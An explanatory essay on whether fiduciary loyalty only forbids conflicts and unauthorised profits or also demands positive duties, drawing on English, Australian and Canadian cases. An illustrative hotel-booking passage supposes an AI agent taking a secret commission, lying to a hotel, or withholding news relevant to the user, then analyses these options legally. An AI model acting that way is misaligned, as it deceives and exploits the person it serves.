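# Does fiduciary loyalty only forbid conflicts, or also require advancing the principal's interests? The legal dispute and its meaning for AI agents

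## What is a duty of loyalty, and what is disputed about it?

A fiduciary is a person whom the law requires to act for someone else, rather than himself, in some matter. Trustees, company directors, solicitors, business partners and agents are the standard examples. The person a fiduciary acts for is called the principal, though judges in trust cases say "beneficiary". Fiduciaries differ from other people who work for others because they owe a duty of loyalty. The UK Supreme Court, in *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), described this loyalty as "single-minded" and linked it to two rules. Under the no-profit rule, a fiduciary must hand over any unauthorised gain made through his position. Under the no-conflict rule, he may not act where his own interest, or a duty to somebody else, conflicts with his duty to the principal. Neither rule applies if the principal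 gives informed consent.

Lawyers accept both rules. They disagree about whether loyalty stops there, or also obliges the fiduciary to do things for the principal.

### Loyalty, care and contract

Private law mostly leaves people free to consider only their own interests, provided they act lawfully, as the McGill law professor Lionel Smith observes in *Prescriptive Fiduciary Duties* (2018). A contract limits that freedom only as far as its terms go. In the words of *Duties and Stakeholder Theory*, a textbook chapter from Boise State University, the parties' responsibilities stop "at the border of the contract". A fiduciary gives up that freedom altogether while acting in the principal's matter.

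Fiduciaries owe such demanding duties because they have discretion. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which the agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. In practice, the principal cannot control every decision. Sitkoff (2013), in *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors*, gives the example of an adviser who should build a portfolio to suit his client's appetite for risk. If his pay rises steeply with returns, he could be pushed to chase the highest expected return instead, exposing the client to more risk than she wanted. She cannot specify every choice in advance or watch him make each one. According to Sitkoff, the fiduciary obligation is modern law's main way of dealing with this problem.

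A person can promise a service without promising loyalty, as *Hopcraft* shows. Car dealers arranged credit for their customers and took commissions from the lenders, which the dealers disclosed only in part or not at all. One commission came to 25% of the sum lent and 55% of the total charge for credit. The court nevertheless held that the dealers were not fiduciaries, because a dealer was plainly trying to close a profitable sale, and offering to find someone the best deal is different from offering to act altruistically. The customer who paid for the 25% commission recovered it, but under a consumer credit statute, because his relationship with the lender was unfair.

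Loyalty also differs from care, the duty to act with reasonable skill and diligence. In *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society*, a 1996 English Court of Appeal case, a solicitor had unwittingly misled a lender about a borrower's other debts, and Lord Justice Millett held that incompetence is not disloyalty. Conversely, if a trustee sells trust land at a fair price to a company in which he owns shares, the beneficiaries can have the sale set aside even if he managed it with great competence. American lawyers generally call the duty of care "fiduciary" too, but they keep it separate from loyalty. Some of a fiduciary's wrongs have nothing to do with his role, as in Smith's example of a lawyer who loses patience with his client and punches him in the face.

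### Where the two readings part

Descriptions of a fiduciary's duties tend to include both things he must do and things he must not do. Getzler (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles in English Common Law*, writes that a fiduciary must attend properly to the task and use his powers in good faith and for proper purposes, and that "above all" he may not take unauthorised profits and must avoid conflicts. Lawyers disagree about which of these duties "loyalty" covers. Valsan (2012), in *Understanding Fiduciary Duties*, sorted their usage into four groups. Some use the word only for the prohibitions, others use it for the prohibitions and positive duties together, a third group varies the meaning with the context, and a fourth adds to the prohibitions a core duty of loyalty that underlies them.

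On the proscriptive reading, loyalty only forbids certain conduct. In a much-quoted passage of *Breen v Williams* (1996), two judges of the High Court of Australia denied that, beyond such prohibitions, Australian law puts fiduciaries under positive duties to act in the principal's interests. On the prescriptive reading, loyalty also requires some conduct, though supporters differ over how much. The two readings can be combined. For example, a Lancaster thesis, *What is the purpose of the ongoing use of fiduciary duties*, treats the particular duties as prohibitions, but treats the obligation of loyalty that gives rise to them as the prescriptive idea that the fiduciary will pursue the principal's best interests.

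Both sides agree that a fiduciary may not neglect the job. Smith, who opposes the proscriptive reading, concedes that the two sides usually agree about what a fiduciary owes and disagree about which of those duties should be called "fiduciary". His test case is a trustee or director who accepts the role and then "stays home with the blinds drawn". On the proscriptive reading, this person may have broken a contract or failed in his duty of care, but he has not been disloyal, because he has done none of the forbidden things. Smith agrees that ordinary carelessness is not disloyal, which would cover a trustee who forgets a deadline. But he thinks someone who consciously ignores the interests he took on has failed in good faith, and he calls that disloyal.

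### Four claims under one word

"Prescriptive" is a loose label, so an argument that supports a modest prescriptive claim can be mistaken for support for an ambitious one. It helps to separate four claims.

The narrowest is that loyalty only forbids, through the two rules already described.

A second claim is that loyalty also governs how a fiduciary uses his powers. A fiduciary power is a legal power over another person's affairs, held for that person's sake, such as a trustee's power to sell. On this claim, the fiduciary must use the power in what he believes to be the principal's best interests, and a court may set aside a use made for the wrong reasons even if there was no conflict and no profit. He has no duty to use the power, but he must decide for the right reasons whether to use it. Valsan's core duty is similar. The fiduciary must exercise judgement on the relevant considerations,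 but he decides how much weight each one deserves.

Under the third claim, a fiduciary must volunteer information relevant to the principal, even if it has nothing to do with a conflict of interest. Someone acting for himself, by contrast, may stay silent as long as he does not lie. Smith gives the examples of a trustee, who must tell the beneficiaries that the trust exists, and an agent, who must report the contracts he has made.

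The fourth claim is that loyalty requires the fiduciary to advance the principal's interests in general. Smith rejects it as firmly as he rejects the first. If he told his lawyer, "Give me all your money", a lawyer with an unlimited duty to further his interests would have to do so. American law uses a similar-sounding formula, which Varsity Tutors' *Business Associations and Relationships*, a study guide, gives as a duty "to act loyally for the principal's benefit". But this duty covers only matters connected with the agency, so it would not require the lawyer to hand over the money.

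Smith accepts the second and third claims. His position is a middle one, which he calls the loyal exercise of judgement.

### One booking, four answers

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as buying and booking on a user's behalf, to find her a hotel room. A room is worth $300 to her. Room A costs $220, so booking it would leave her $80 better off. Room B is just as good but costs $260, which cuts her gain to $40, and the hotel pays the agent's provider a secret commission of $30. The agent could also get Room A for $150 by lying to the hotel, which would raise her gain to $150. If it does nothing, she gains $0. The agent has also learned that the event she is travelling to has moved, which she does not know.

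Software owes no legal duties, so any duty here would fall on the provider. After *Hopcraft*, a court might not treat a commercial provider as a fiduciary, but this example assumes that the provider is one. The table applies each claim by itself, without any other rule.

| What the agent does | Her gain | Loyalty only forbids | Loyalty governs powers | Loyalty requires disclosure | Loyalty requires advancing her interests |
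|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books Room A honestly | $80 | Permits | Permits, if the agent judges it best for her | Permits | Forbids, since the lie gains her more |
| Books Room B for the secret commission | $40 | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids the secrecy, not the room | Forbids |
| Lies and gets Room A for $150 | $150 | Permits | Permits, if the agent judges it best for her | Permits | Demands |
| Does nothing | $0 | Permits | Permits, if the agent has weighed her interests | Permits | Forbids |
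| Keeps quiet about the event | varies | Permits | Permits, but the agent must weigh the news before booking | Forbids | Forbids |

The first claim rules out only the commission. Its remedy would still leave her short, because a provider that hands over the $30 brings her gain in Room B to $70, which is $10 less than in Room A. The second claim rules out choosing Room B because the agent knew of an equally good and cheaper room and did not choose for her sake. It gives no reason against the lie, except the practical one that the hotel might find out and cancel.

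The fourth claim has the opposite problem. Of the listed courses, it requires the lie, and without a limit it requires even more, since she would be better off still if the provider paid for the room itself and left her the full $300. The example of the lawyer's money has the same problem.

Disclosure may matter most, even though it does not determine which room to book. The gains in the table assume that she still wants to make the trip. If the move has made the room useless to her and she cannot cancel, an honest booking of Room A loses $220, and doing nothing is the best of the four options.

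No legal system applies any of these claims alone. The provider's contract with the woman obliges it to attempt the booking, which rules out doing nothing. The duty of care requires a competent comparison of prices, and fraud law forbids the lie regardless of who gains from it. With the no-conflict rule added, the only option left is Room A at $220, on either reading of loyalty. The two readings can still differ about the news of the event.

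### What turns on the label

If the other rules already cover so much, the classification might seem to be only a matter of naming. *Four Questions on Fiduciaries* (Worthington, 2016) reduces the subject to "who, what, and so what?", and litigants care about the last question.

The first difference is in remedies. In the hotel case, a claim for breach of contract or of care would let the woman recover her loss, the $40 difference between the two rooms. Had Room B also cost $220, she could recover nothing. With a claim for disloyalty, she could recover the $30 either way. In *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court had to decide how strict this rule is, because the fiduciaries wanted to keep whatever profits they would have earned anyway had they stayed loyal. Seven judges, an unusually large panel, unanimously refused.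 According to Taylor Wessing's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, the majority treated the duty to return such profits as a duty in its own right. A breach of fiduciary duty may also lead to other remedies, such as an order that undoes a transaction, though each has its own conditions. These remedies matter little to someone whose fiduciary merely did nothing, since that fiduciary will seldom have made a profit to hand over.

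Whether a duty counts as fiduciary can determine whether an accomplice is liable, even where the wrong was an omission. English and Australian courts hold outsiders liable for knowingly or dishonestly helping in a breach of trust or fiduciary duty, but this rule does not extend to breaches of other duties. The lenders in *Hopcraft* were not liable for the dealers' secret commissions because the dealers were not fiduciaries. In the UK Supreme Court's *Stevens (Respondent) v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd (In Liquidation) and another* (2025), Mr Stevens had dishonestly assisted a company director. The director had made profits in breach of duty, which therefore belonged in equity to the company, and had then caused the company to lose them through a second breach. Stevens argued that both steps were parts of one fraudulent scheme. Mondaq's *Supreme Court clarifies remedies available against dishonest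 assistant* reports that the court restored the order against him, with Lord Burrows dissenting.

Smith points out an odd result of the proscriptive reading. Someone who knowingly helps a trustee withhold information from the beneficiaries may be liable, because the trustee has committed a breach of trust. But if withholding information is not a breach of fiduciary duty, someone who gives the same help to a fiduciary who is not a trustee would not be liable. A defender of the reading could answer that trusts have always had their own rules, but that does little to justify treating the two helpers differently.

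The last difference appears in situations that no document foresaw. Canada's federal company statute requires directors to act honestly and with a view to the corporation's best interests, but it does not mention business opportunities that a director might divert to himself. Canadian courts have still applied the fiduciary rules on such opportunities, and to do so they needed a view of what loyalty is for. The news about the moved event raises the same kind of problem on a smaller scale. The woman asked for a room, and her contract with the provider may well not cover anything else the agent finds out. On the proscriptive reading, she would have to show that the task, or the care it called for, included passing on such news. If loyalty requires disclosure, she need only show that the agent had the information and that it was relevant to the booking.

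## What does loyalty forbid in English and Australian law?

Both readings of loyalty include the no-profit and no-conflict rules, which English judges settled long before lawyers began to argue about whether loyalty contains anything more. The usual starting point is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. As the lease neared expiry, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child, but the landlord refused because a child could not be bound to pay the rent. The trustee then took a lease in his own name. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered him to transfer it to the child and pay over the profits he had made since the renewal. Lord King accepted that this might seem hard, since the trustee was the only person who could not have the lease. But he expected that few beneficiaries would get a renewal if trustees could take leases for themselves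 whenever a landlord refused.

### When a profit belongs to the principal

The trustee in *Keech* took nothing that the child could have had. In the twentieth century the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, went further and applied the rule to fiduciaries who had made their principals richer.

*Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942) concerned a company that owned a cinema and wanted to lease two more through a subsidiary. The landlord wanted personal guarantees from the directors unless the subsidiary had £5,000 of paid-up capital. The company could afford only 2,000 shares at £1 each, so four of its directors took 500 shares each, the chairman found outside investors for another 500, and the company's solicitor took the last 500. About three weeks later the shareholders sold both companies, at a profit of £2 16s 1d on each share in the subsidiary, which gave each of the four directors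 about £1,402. The buyers, who now controlled the company, had it sue to recover the profits. The judges accepted that the directors had acted honestly and that the company could not have paid for the shares itself. They still ordered the four to hand over their profits, because they had obtained the shares only by being directors. The chairman was not liable because he had bought nothing for himself, and the solicitor was not liable because the board had asked him to buy his shares. The buyers in effect recovered about £5,600 of the price they had willingly paid.

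In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust held 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. The trust's solicitor, Mr Boardman, and one of the beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, thought the company would do better under new control. The trustees could not buy more shares without a court's permission, and the trustee who ran the trust's affairs did not want to. So the two men bought 21,986 shares with their own money, helped by information they had gained while representing the trust. They then sold some of the company's assets and returned cash to the shareholders. They made about £75,000, and the trust made about £47,000 on its own shares. Another beneficiary, John Phipps, sued for his five-eighteenths of the men's profit and won by three votes to two. His share came to roughly £20,800, less an allowance for the men's work and skill, which the courts said should be generous.

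A principal who relies on the no-profit rule has to show that the defendant was a fiduciary and that the profit came from that position, but she need not show a loss. It is often hard to decide how far the position extends. In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), the car-finance case, the UK Supreme Court approved an earlier remark by Lord Wilberforce that a person may be a fiduciary for some of his activities and not for others. Lord Wilberforce's case concerned the secretary of a society for Dutch immigrants in New Zealand, who had published a newspaper at his own risk and with the society's agreement. He owed the society loyalty in running its affairs, but the newspaper belonged to him.

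Leaving the job does not always end the liability either. XXIV Old Buildings' *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd [2025] UKSC 10*, a note from a set of barristers' chambers, explains that a fiduciary must account for a profit he makes afterwards if it derives from the relationship, for instance because he learned of the opportunity while still in post. The High Court of Australia reached a similar result in *Chan v Zacharia* (1984). Two doctors had dissolved their partnership, and one took a new lease of the surgery for himself. The court held that he had to hold it for both of them.

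### When duty and interest conflict

A fiduciary can break the no-conflict rule without making any profit. In *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie* (1854), the chairman of a railway company was also a partner in a firm that agreed to supply the railway with iron fittings for its track. As chairman, he should have pushed the price down, but as a partner in the supplier he gained if it stayed up. The railway refused to take the full order, and the firm sued. The House of Lords held that the railway could escape the contract and would not consider whether the terms were fair, though they might have been the best on offer.

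Courts do not treat every imaginable clash of interests as a conflict. Lord Upjohn, dissenting in *Boardman*, asked whether a reasonable person looking at the facts would see a "real sensible possibility" of conflict. He saw none, because the trustees did not intend to buy the shares. Two judges in the majority thought that the trustees might still have asked Mr Boardman whether to seek a court's permission to buy, and that he could not have given disinterested advice while he wanted the shares himself. The two sides largely agreed on the rule, but not on how remote a possibility it covers.

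The competing interest may also belong to somebody else, as when a solicitor acts for both the buyer and the seller of a house. Serving several people does not always create a conflict. A trustee who must decide which family members receive money will disappoint some of them, but the Supreme Court held in *Hopcraft* that he is loyal to all of them if he chooses impartially and has no interest of his own. The duty also depends on what the principal agreed to. In *Kelly v Cooper*, a 1992 appeal from Bermuda, an estate agent was selling two neighbouring houses and did not tell one owner that the prospective buyer of his house had already agreed to buy the one next door. The judges found no breach, since everyone who hires an estate agent knows that he acts for competing sellers and must keep each one's confidences.

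### Why honesty and a fair price are no defence

Judges have given two main reasons for refusing to hear these defences. The first is that the fiduciary usually controls the documents and knows what happened, so a court trying to find out whether a deal was fair would often have to rely on the person it suspected. Lord Eldon gave this reason in 1803, in a case about a bankrupt's property, and doubted that any court could discover the truth in most such cases. The second reason is deterrence. If honest fiduciaries could keep their profits, dishonest ones would claim to have been honest. The two rules exist to stop fiduciaries from being "tempted by human frailty" to fall short of loyalty, a phrase of Lord Briggs's that Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits* quotes.

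Under either reason, some fiduciaries who did no harm will have to pay, and *Rukhadze* tested that result. Three men worked for a business that planned to recover a dead Georgian businessman's assets for his family, and they diverted the work to themselves. They made about $179 million. The trial judge let them keep a quarter for their efforts, which left them owing the $134 million that Taylor Wessing reports.

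On appeal, they argued that they could have earned the money without any breach. That argument depended on what their actual profit was compared with. Suppose a director takes for himself a £100 contract that his company wanted. If he had left the contract alone, he would have made nothing from it, so the breach produced the whole £100. If he had resigned properly and then bid openly, he might have won the same £100, and on that comparison the breach produced nothing. The men's argument relied on the second comparison, which no judge accepted.

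The judges gave different reasons, according to the Supreme Court's official summary of the case. Lord Briggs, for the majority, said that the obligation deters because it is inevitable, and that asking what else the fiduciary might have done would weaken it. In his view, the profits belong to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes them. Lord Leggatt thought the profit must result from the breach, but compared it with what the men would have made if they had not exploited the opportunity, which was nothing. He also rejected the name "profit rule", and thought a fiduciary must not use the principal's property, information or opportunities for himself or for any other unauthorised purpose. Lord Burrows treated the payment as a remedy for a wrong and saw no reason to overrule *Regal* and *Boardman*. Lady Rose pointed out that Parliament had recently written the directors' rules into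 the Companies Act 2006, and thought any change was a matter for Parliament. Academics also disagree. The Oxford professor Robert Stevens preferred Lord Briggs's analysis in an email to colleagues on the day of judgment (Stevens (2025), in *Rukhadze*), whereas Wilde, in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, questions the majority's approach and, at least in part, the outcome.

Lord Briggs answered the complaint of harshness by pointing to the allowance for work and skill, which let the three men keep around $45 million. But the allowance is at the court's discretion, so a fiduciary cannot count on it when deciding what to do.

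### What counts as consent

The only real defence is that the principal knew all the material facts and agreed. A profit can be unauthorised even if it is not secret. In *Boardman*, the solicitor wrote to the beneficiaries about his plans before he bought most of the shares, but the trial judge found that he had not told John Phipps enough for John's consent to count.

In *Hopcraft*, the Supreme Court said that if the person who receives a payment is a fiduciary, partial disclosure does not protect the payer, and only fully informed consent will do. One lender's standard terms said that it "may" pay the broker a commission and that the customer could ask for the amount. Lower courts had sometimes treated such a warning as enough to prevent the payment from being a bribe, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

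Who can consent depends on the relationship. The directors in *Regal* could have protected themselves by asking the company's shareholders to approve their purchase. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors with no stake in the matter can now authorise some conflicts. The child in *Keech* was too young to consent to anything, so his trustee could not protect himself by getting consent.

Because consent requires disclosure, a fiduciary who wants to keep a profit has to speak up in practice. On the proscriptive reading, disclosure is only a condition of doing something the law would otherwise forbid, not a duty, so a fiduciary who gives up the profit need not say anything. Smith observes that the High Court of Australia had begun to describe disclosure in this way by 1997, in *Maguire v Makaronis*.

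### What the principal can recover

A fiduciary who receives an unauthorised profit holds it on a constructive trust, which means a court treats the money as the principal's property although nobody intended to create a trust. The principal can therefore take the money ahead of other creditors if the fiduciary is insolvent, and can claim the gains if he has invested it well. In *Attorney General for Hong Kong v Reid* (1993), a prosecutor had used bribes to buy houses in New Zealand, and the Hong Kong government could claim the houses, including any rise in their value. English law was uncertain about whether the trust covered bribes and secret commissions until 2014, when the UK Supreme Court held in *FHR v Cedar* that it did. The agent in that case had negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for €211.5 million and had taken €10 million from the seller.

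The principal can instead ask for compensation, but then she must prove a loss. She can also ask the court to undo the transaction, which it may refuse to do. Her rights against outsiders who helped are narrower. The case of Mr Johnson, the customer in *Hopcraft* whose dealer took the 25% commission, shows how the claims differ. The commission was £1,650.95, and the trial judge found no evidence that he had paid more than he needed to. The dealer was not a fiduciary, but this example assumes that it was.

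| Claim | Against whom | What he would have to show | What he would recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission itself | Dealer | That the dealer received it without his fully informed consent | £1,650.95 |
| Compensation | Dealer, and the lender if it dishonestly helped | A loss resulting from the breach | His loss, which on the evidence was probably nothing |
| The lender's own profit | Lender | That the lender dishonestly helped, and profited by doing so | That profit |
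| Bribery, a common-law claim | Lender | That the lender paid his fiduciary without his fully informed consent | £1,650.95, without proof of loss |
| Undoing the loan in equity | Lender | Grounds that persuade the court to use its discretion | Each side returns what it received |

Australian judges apply the same rules but have sometimes limited the profits a disloyal fiduciary must hand over. In *Warman v Dwyer* (1995), a manager took over a distribution business that his employer wanted to keep. The High Court of Australia ordered him and his companies to hand over only the first two years' profits, less an allowance, because later profits came more from their own work.

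Remedies that take away a fiduciary's gains are better suited to enforcing prohibitions than duties to act. This may be one reason why the idea that loyalty only forbids conduct seemed natural once someone had stated it.

### How loyalty came to be only negative

The judges in *Keech*, *Regal* and *Boardman* had to decide whether someone could keep a gain, so they didn't need to decide whether loyalty contained anything besides the prohibitions. The claim that it contains only prohibitions came later, and Smith traces it to the 1980s.

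Smith traces the distinction between fiduciary duties and a fiduciary's other duties to *Girardet v Crease* (1987). In that case, Justice Southin of the Supreme Court of British Columbia objected to lawyers pleading a solicitor's ordinary negligence as a breach of fiduciary duty, because not every wrong that a fiduciary commits is a breach of *fiduciary* duty. She added that an allegation of such a breach carried "the stench of dishonesty". Smith thinks she was mistaken about that, and he is plainly right, since the directors in *Regal* were liable even though they had acted honestly. But her main point was sound, and the Supreme Court of Canada adopted it two years later.

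The Australian scholar Paul Finn, who later became a judge, opened his paper *The Fiduciary Principle* (1989) with a quotation from Southin. He went further than she had, arguing that the fiduciary principle operates only when a fiduciary improperly pursues his own interest or a third party's. This does not follow from Southin's remark, because one can agree that a solicitor's carelessness is not disloyal and still think that he has some positive duties of loyalty. According to Smith, Finn offered no sustained argument for the extra step, and *Girardet* was the only authority he cited for it. In a 1977 book, Finn himself had listed many fiduciary duties, a good number of which required action.

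In *Breen v Williams* (1996), Justices Dawson and Toohey cited Finn's paper for the proposition that what the law exacts from a fiduciary is loyalty. Justices Gaudron and McHugh cited it just before they denied that fiduciaries owe positive duties to act in their principals' interests. Only Gaudron and McHugh stated the full negative doctrine, but a majority of the High Court adopted it in *Pilmer v Duke Group* (2001). There, a company had bought another business for far more than it was worth after accountants reported that the price was fair. The company claimed that the accountants had been disloyal as well as negligent. The majority answered that fiduciary duties are proscriptive and do not include a quasi-tortious duty to act solely in the principal's best interests. Justice Kirby doubted this.

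English judges moved in the same direction, but less far. In *Mothew*, also decided in 1996, a solicitor made a mistake about a borrower's undisclosed debt of only £3,350. Lord Justice Millett adopted Southin's point and held that the mistake was not disloyal. However, his list of what loyalty involves begins with a duty to act in good faith, followed by the prohibitions on profits and conflicts. Smith relies on good faith for his claim that deliberate idleness is disloyal, so a lawyer can accept all of *Mothew* without accepting *Breen*.

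English lawyers also cite *Attorney General v Blake* (1998). George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, published his memoirs from Moscow, and the government tried to stop his publisher from paying him the remaining £90,000 or so. The Court of Appeal held that he no longer owed the Crown a duty of loyalty because his employment had ended. The House of Lords later awarded the Crown the money for breach of contract. Writers often credit Lord Woolf's judgment in the Court of Appeal with the idea that equity tells a fiduciary what he must not do, not what he ought to do. But Lord Woolf also said, in a passage quoted in Worthington's *Fiduciaries Then and Now* (2021), that a fiduciary relationship arises "whenever one party undertakes to act in the interests of another". The two statements are compatible if the undertaking is positive and the special rules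 that protect it are negative, but the first statement alone leaves out the undertaking.

The work of Len Sealy, a Cambridge company lawyer, in the early 1960s is a serious difficulty for Smith's dating. Sealy rejected the search for a single definition of a fiduciary and instead sorted fiduciaries into classes and asked which rules applied to each. According to Worthington, his former student, he wanted lawyers to ask what purpose disclosure served, and he "decried the idea there might be a duty to disclose". So one important part of the negative view was in print in 1963, more than twenty years before *Girardet*.

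This qualifies Smith's claim without overturning it. Sealy doubted one positive duty, which is different from holding that loyalty contains none, and his class-by-class method fits poorly with such a general claim. Worthington's references also suggest that the general claim is recent. She names several writers who, like Lord Justice Millett, use "fiduciary" only in the narrow sense, and the earliest work on her list is Finn's 1989 paper. Smith also has evidence from before the 1960s. In 1914, when Lord Haldane was about to give judgment in *Nocton v Lord Ashburton*, a case about a solicitor's bad advice, he told the jurist Sir Frederick Pollock that it concerned a "positive fiduciary duty", as Pollock reported in a letter at the time. The prohibitions are centuries old, Sealy's scepticism about disclosure dates from the 1960s, and the claim that loyalty consists only of prohibitions dates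 from about 1989.

Its standing in Australia is also less secure than the quotations suggest. The High Court has repeated it several times since *Pilmer*. But Smith reports an unpublished analysis by the barrister Glenn Newton, who argues that the court has never had to decide the point and that older authority goes against it. In 2012 the Federal Court of Australia said that fiduciary law also covers the misuse of a fiduciary's powers, even without a conflict or a profit. Finn, who sat on that case, has since returned to a wider use of the word "fiduciary".

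### Two patients who asked for their records

The negative doctrine made a visible difference when the highest courts of Canada and Australia gave opposite answers to patients who asked for their medical records.

In *McInerney v MacDonald* (1992), a Canadian patient who was worried about treatment she had received over many years asked her current doctor for her whole file. Dr McInerney handed over her own notes but not the earlier doctors' reports, and suggested that the patient ask those doctors for them. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered access to the whole file. Justice La Forest, who wrote the judgment, accepted that the doctor owned the paper. But he held that the patient kept an interest in the information, which she had entrusted to her doctors for her own benefit, and that the doctor's fiduciary duty therefore included showing it to her. A doctor could refuse only on reasonable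 grounds, such as a risk of harm to the patient, and would have to justify the refusal in court.

Julie Breen had received silicone breast implants in Australia and wanted her medical records for litigation in the United States against the manufacturer. Dr Williams offered to release them if she gave up any claims against him, and she refused. She relied on the Canadian case, but the judges unanimously rejected her claim. They found no term in her contract that gave her access and no property right in the records. On fiduciary duty, Dawson and Toohey dismissed the Canadian approach as "assertion rather than analysis". Gaudron and McHugh saw no conflict of interest and no unauthorised profit, so they found no fiduciary obligation to enforce. They added that a general duty to act in the patient's interests would require a doctor to tell patients whenever he had treated them negligently, and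 they did not think the law required that.

The courts disagreed mainly because they began with different questions. La Forest asked why the doctor held the information, concluded that it was held for the patient, and derived a duty from that. The Australian judges asked whether the doctor's conduct fell under one of the two prohibitions. They were also less willing to create a right that they thought should come from a legislature. Australian privacy legislation gave patients a right of access a few years later.

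Smith calls the jibe about assertion unjustified, and it does seem unfair to *McInerney*, since La Forest gave a reason for the duty. That reason may apply too widely, though, because many people hold information about others, who supplied it for their own benefit, and few of those holders are fiduciaries. The Australian judges' reasoning also had a gap. Dr Williams had offered the records in exchange for protection from being sued, which looks much like using his position to serve his own interest. A court could have objected to that offer without accepting any positive duty.

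### How the UK Supreme Court now describes loyalty

The judges in *Rukhadze* and *Hopcraft* did not have to decide whether a fiduciary can be disloyal by doing nothing, so their 2025 descriptions of loyalty do not settle the question. Those descriptions are still the fullest recent guide to English law on loyalty.

The official summary of *Rukhadze* describes the obligation to hand over profits as "one of the ways" in which the duty of loyalty shows itself, which leaves room for others. The majority also treated the obligation as more than a prohibition, because a fiduciary who has made an unauthorised profit must reveal it and pay it over without waiting for a demand or court order. Even the no-profit rule therefore requires some action, but only from a fiduciary who has already made a gain.

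*Hopcraft* contains language that supports both sides. The court wrote that a fiduciary "acts for and only for another", and that loyalty in this strong sense requires "an attitude of altruism". But when the judges explained what this means, they mostly described what a fiduciary cannot do. He cannot use his powers to benefit himself, and he must have undertaken to exclude his own interests and those of third parties. They also adopted Lord Justice Millett's narrow use of "fiduciary duty", which covers only duties specific to fiduciaries. They cited *Breen* on how fiduciary duties arise, including the effect of a detailed contract, but did not take up its statement that fiduciaries have no positive duties.

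The court said that when a person undertakes loyalty, or acts in such a way that a court treats him as having undertaken it, equity imposes the no-profit and no-conflict rules, "which protect" that loyalty. If the rules protect loyalty, loyalty is something other than the rules. This is closer to the fourth usage Valsan identifies, in which a core duty underlies the prohibitions, than to *Breen*. A defender of the proscriptive reading can reply that the rules protect only the fiduciary's ordinary job, which contract and the duty of care already enforce, and the judgment does not rule this out.

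Clover Alcolea (2025), in *UK Supreme Court on Fiduciaries (Again)*, was surprised that *Hopcraft* was unanimous after the split reasoning in *Rukhadze*. He pointed out that Lord Burrows, who had disagreed with Lord Briggs in the earlier cases, did not hear *Hopcraft*. The unanimity is therefore weak evidence that the court has resolved its differences. In Australia, the High Court used similar language the same year in *Naaman v Jaken Properties*, where a creditor of a trust's former trustee argued that the new trustee owed the former one a fiduciary duty. The majority disagreed, holding that a person's vulnerability to someone else matters only if it suggests that the other is responsible for acting in that person's interests "to the exclusion of" his own.

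## When do courts in England and the Commonwealth require a fiduciary to act?

The two prohibitions protect a principal well when her fiduciary has gained something, because a court can take the gain from him, but they help her less when she loses money because he kept quiet. The English Court of Appeal dealt with such a loss in *Item Software v Fassihi* (2004), and its decision is hard to reconcile with the view that loyalty consists only of prohibitions.

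### The director who did not confess

A major part of Item Software's business was distributing the products of another company, Isograph. In November 1998, Item decided to negotiate better terms, according to *own up own up*, a note by the law firm Thompsons. Mr Fassihi, Item's sales and marketing director, encouraged the managing director to bargain hard while secretly approaching Isograph to try to win the contract for himself. *Directorial Disclosure* (Armour and Conaglen, 2005) adds that he disparaged each side to the other. The talks failed, and Isograph gave notice ending the contract in May 2000. Fassihi did not win the contract either. Item dismissed him and sued him for its lost profits.

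Fassihi's secret approach broke the no-conflict rule, but he had made no profit to hand over, and Item could recover compensation only for a loss that a breach had caused. The trial judge's findings, set out in Ho and Lee's *A Director's Duty to Confess*, made recovery difficult. The table shows what would have happened if Fassihi had behaved differently.

| What Fassihi might have done | Would Item have kept the contract? |
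|---|---|
| Not encouraged the hard line | No, the managing director would have bargained just as hard |
| Not approached Isograph | No, his approach did not cause the loss |
| Approached Isograph, but told Item about it | Yes, the shock would have led the managing director to accept Isograph's terms |

Item could therefore win only if Fassihi had a duty to report his own misconduct. The trial judge held that he did, and the Court of Appeal agreed, so Fassihi was liable for the lost profits. Humphreys' *Director betrayed loyalty to his company* reports that he won a smaller point on appeal, keeping his claim to salary up to the day of his dismissal.

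Oddly, the compensation left Item better off than if Fassihi had been loyal throughout, because Item would have lost the contract anyway. The court compared what happened with what would have happened if he had disclosed his disloyalty, rather than if he had never been disloyal. That comparison makes sense only if his silence was a separate wrong.

Lady Justice Arden, who gave the judgment, relied on a director's general duty to act in what he in good faith considers to be the company's best interests. She did not want to create a separate duty to confess, because she feared that duties, and arguments about their breadth, would multiply. Item was trying to renew an important contract while Fassihi, its sales director, was competing for it. He could not reasonably have thought that Item was better off not knowing. By staying silent, he failed to do what he must have known was best for the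 company, and so he broke the general duty. The only objection she could see was that no court had applied the duty to this situation before, and she did not think that was a good reason to refuse.

It was novel. In *Bell v Lever Brothers* (1932), the House of Lords held that an employee need not reveal his own misconduct, even when his employer is about to sign an agreement ending his employment. Later courts required some senior employees to report their colleagues' misconduct, even if doing so would expose their own part in it. An executive might therefore have to confess if he had conspired with his subordinates, but not if he had cheated alone. Arden confined *Bell* to its circumstances and removed this inconsistency for directors.

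### How far a duty based on good faith extends

Ho and Lee, writing in 2007, thought the result in *Fassihi* defensible but the reasoning too broad. After *Fassihi*, silence alone could be a breach, but in the earlier cases that Arden relied on, directors had also taken an opportunity for themselves. For example, the two directors in *Bhullar v Bhullar* (2003) bought a property next to one their company owned, without telling the company. They were liable for the purchase, even though the company had suspended its property purchases, and their silence only deprived them of the defence of consent.

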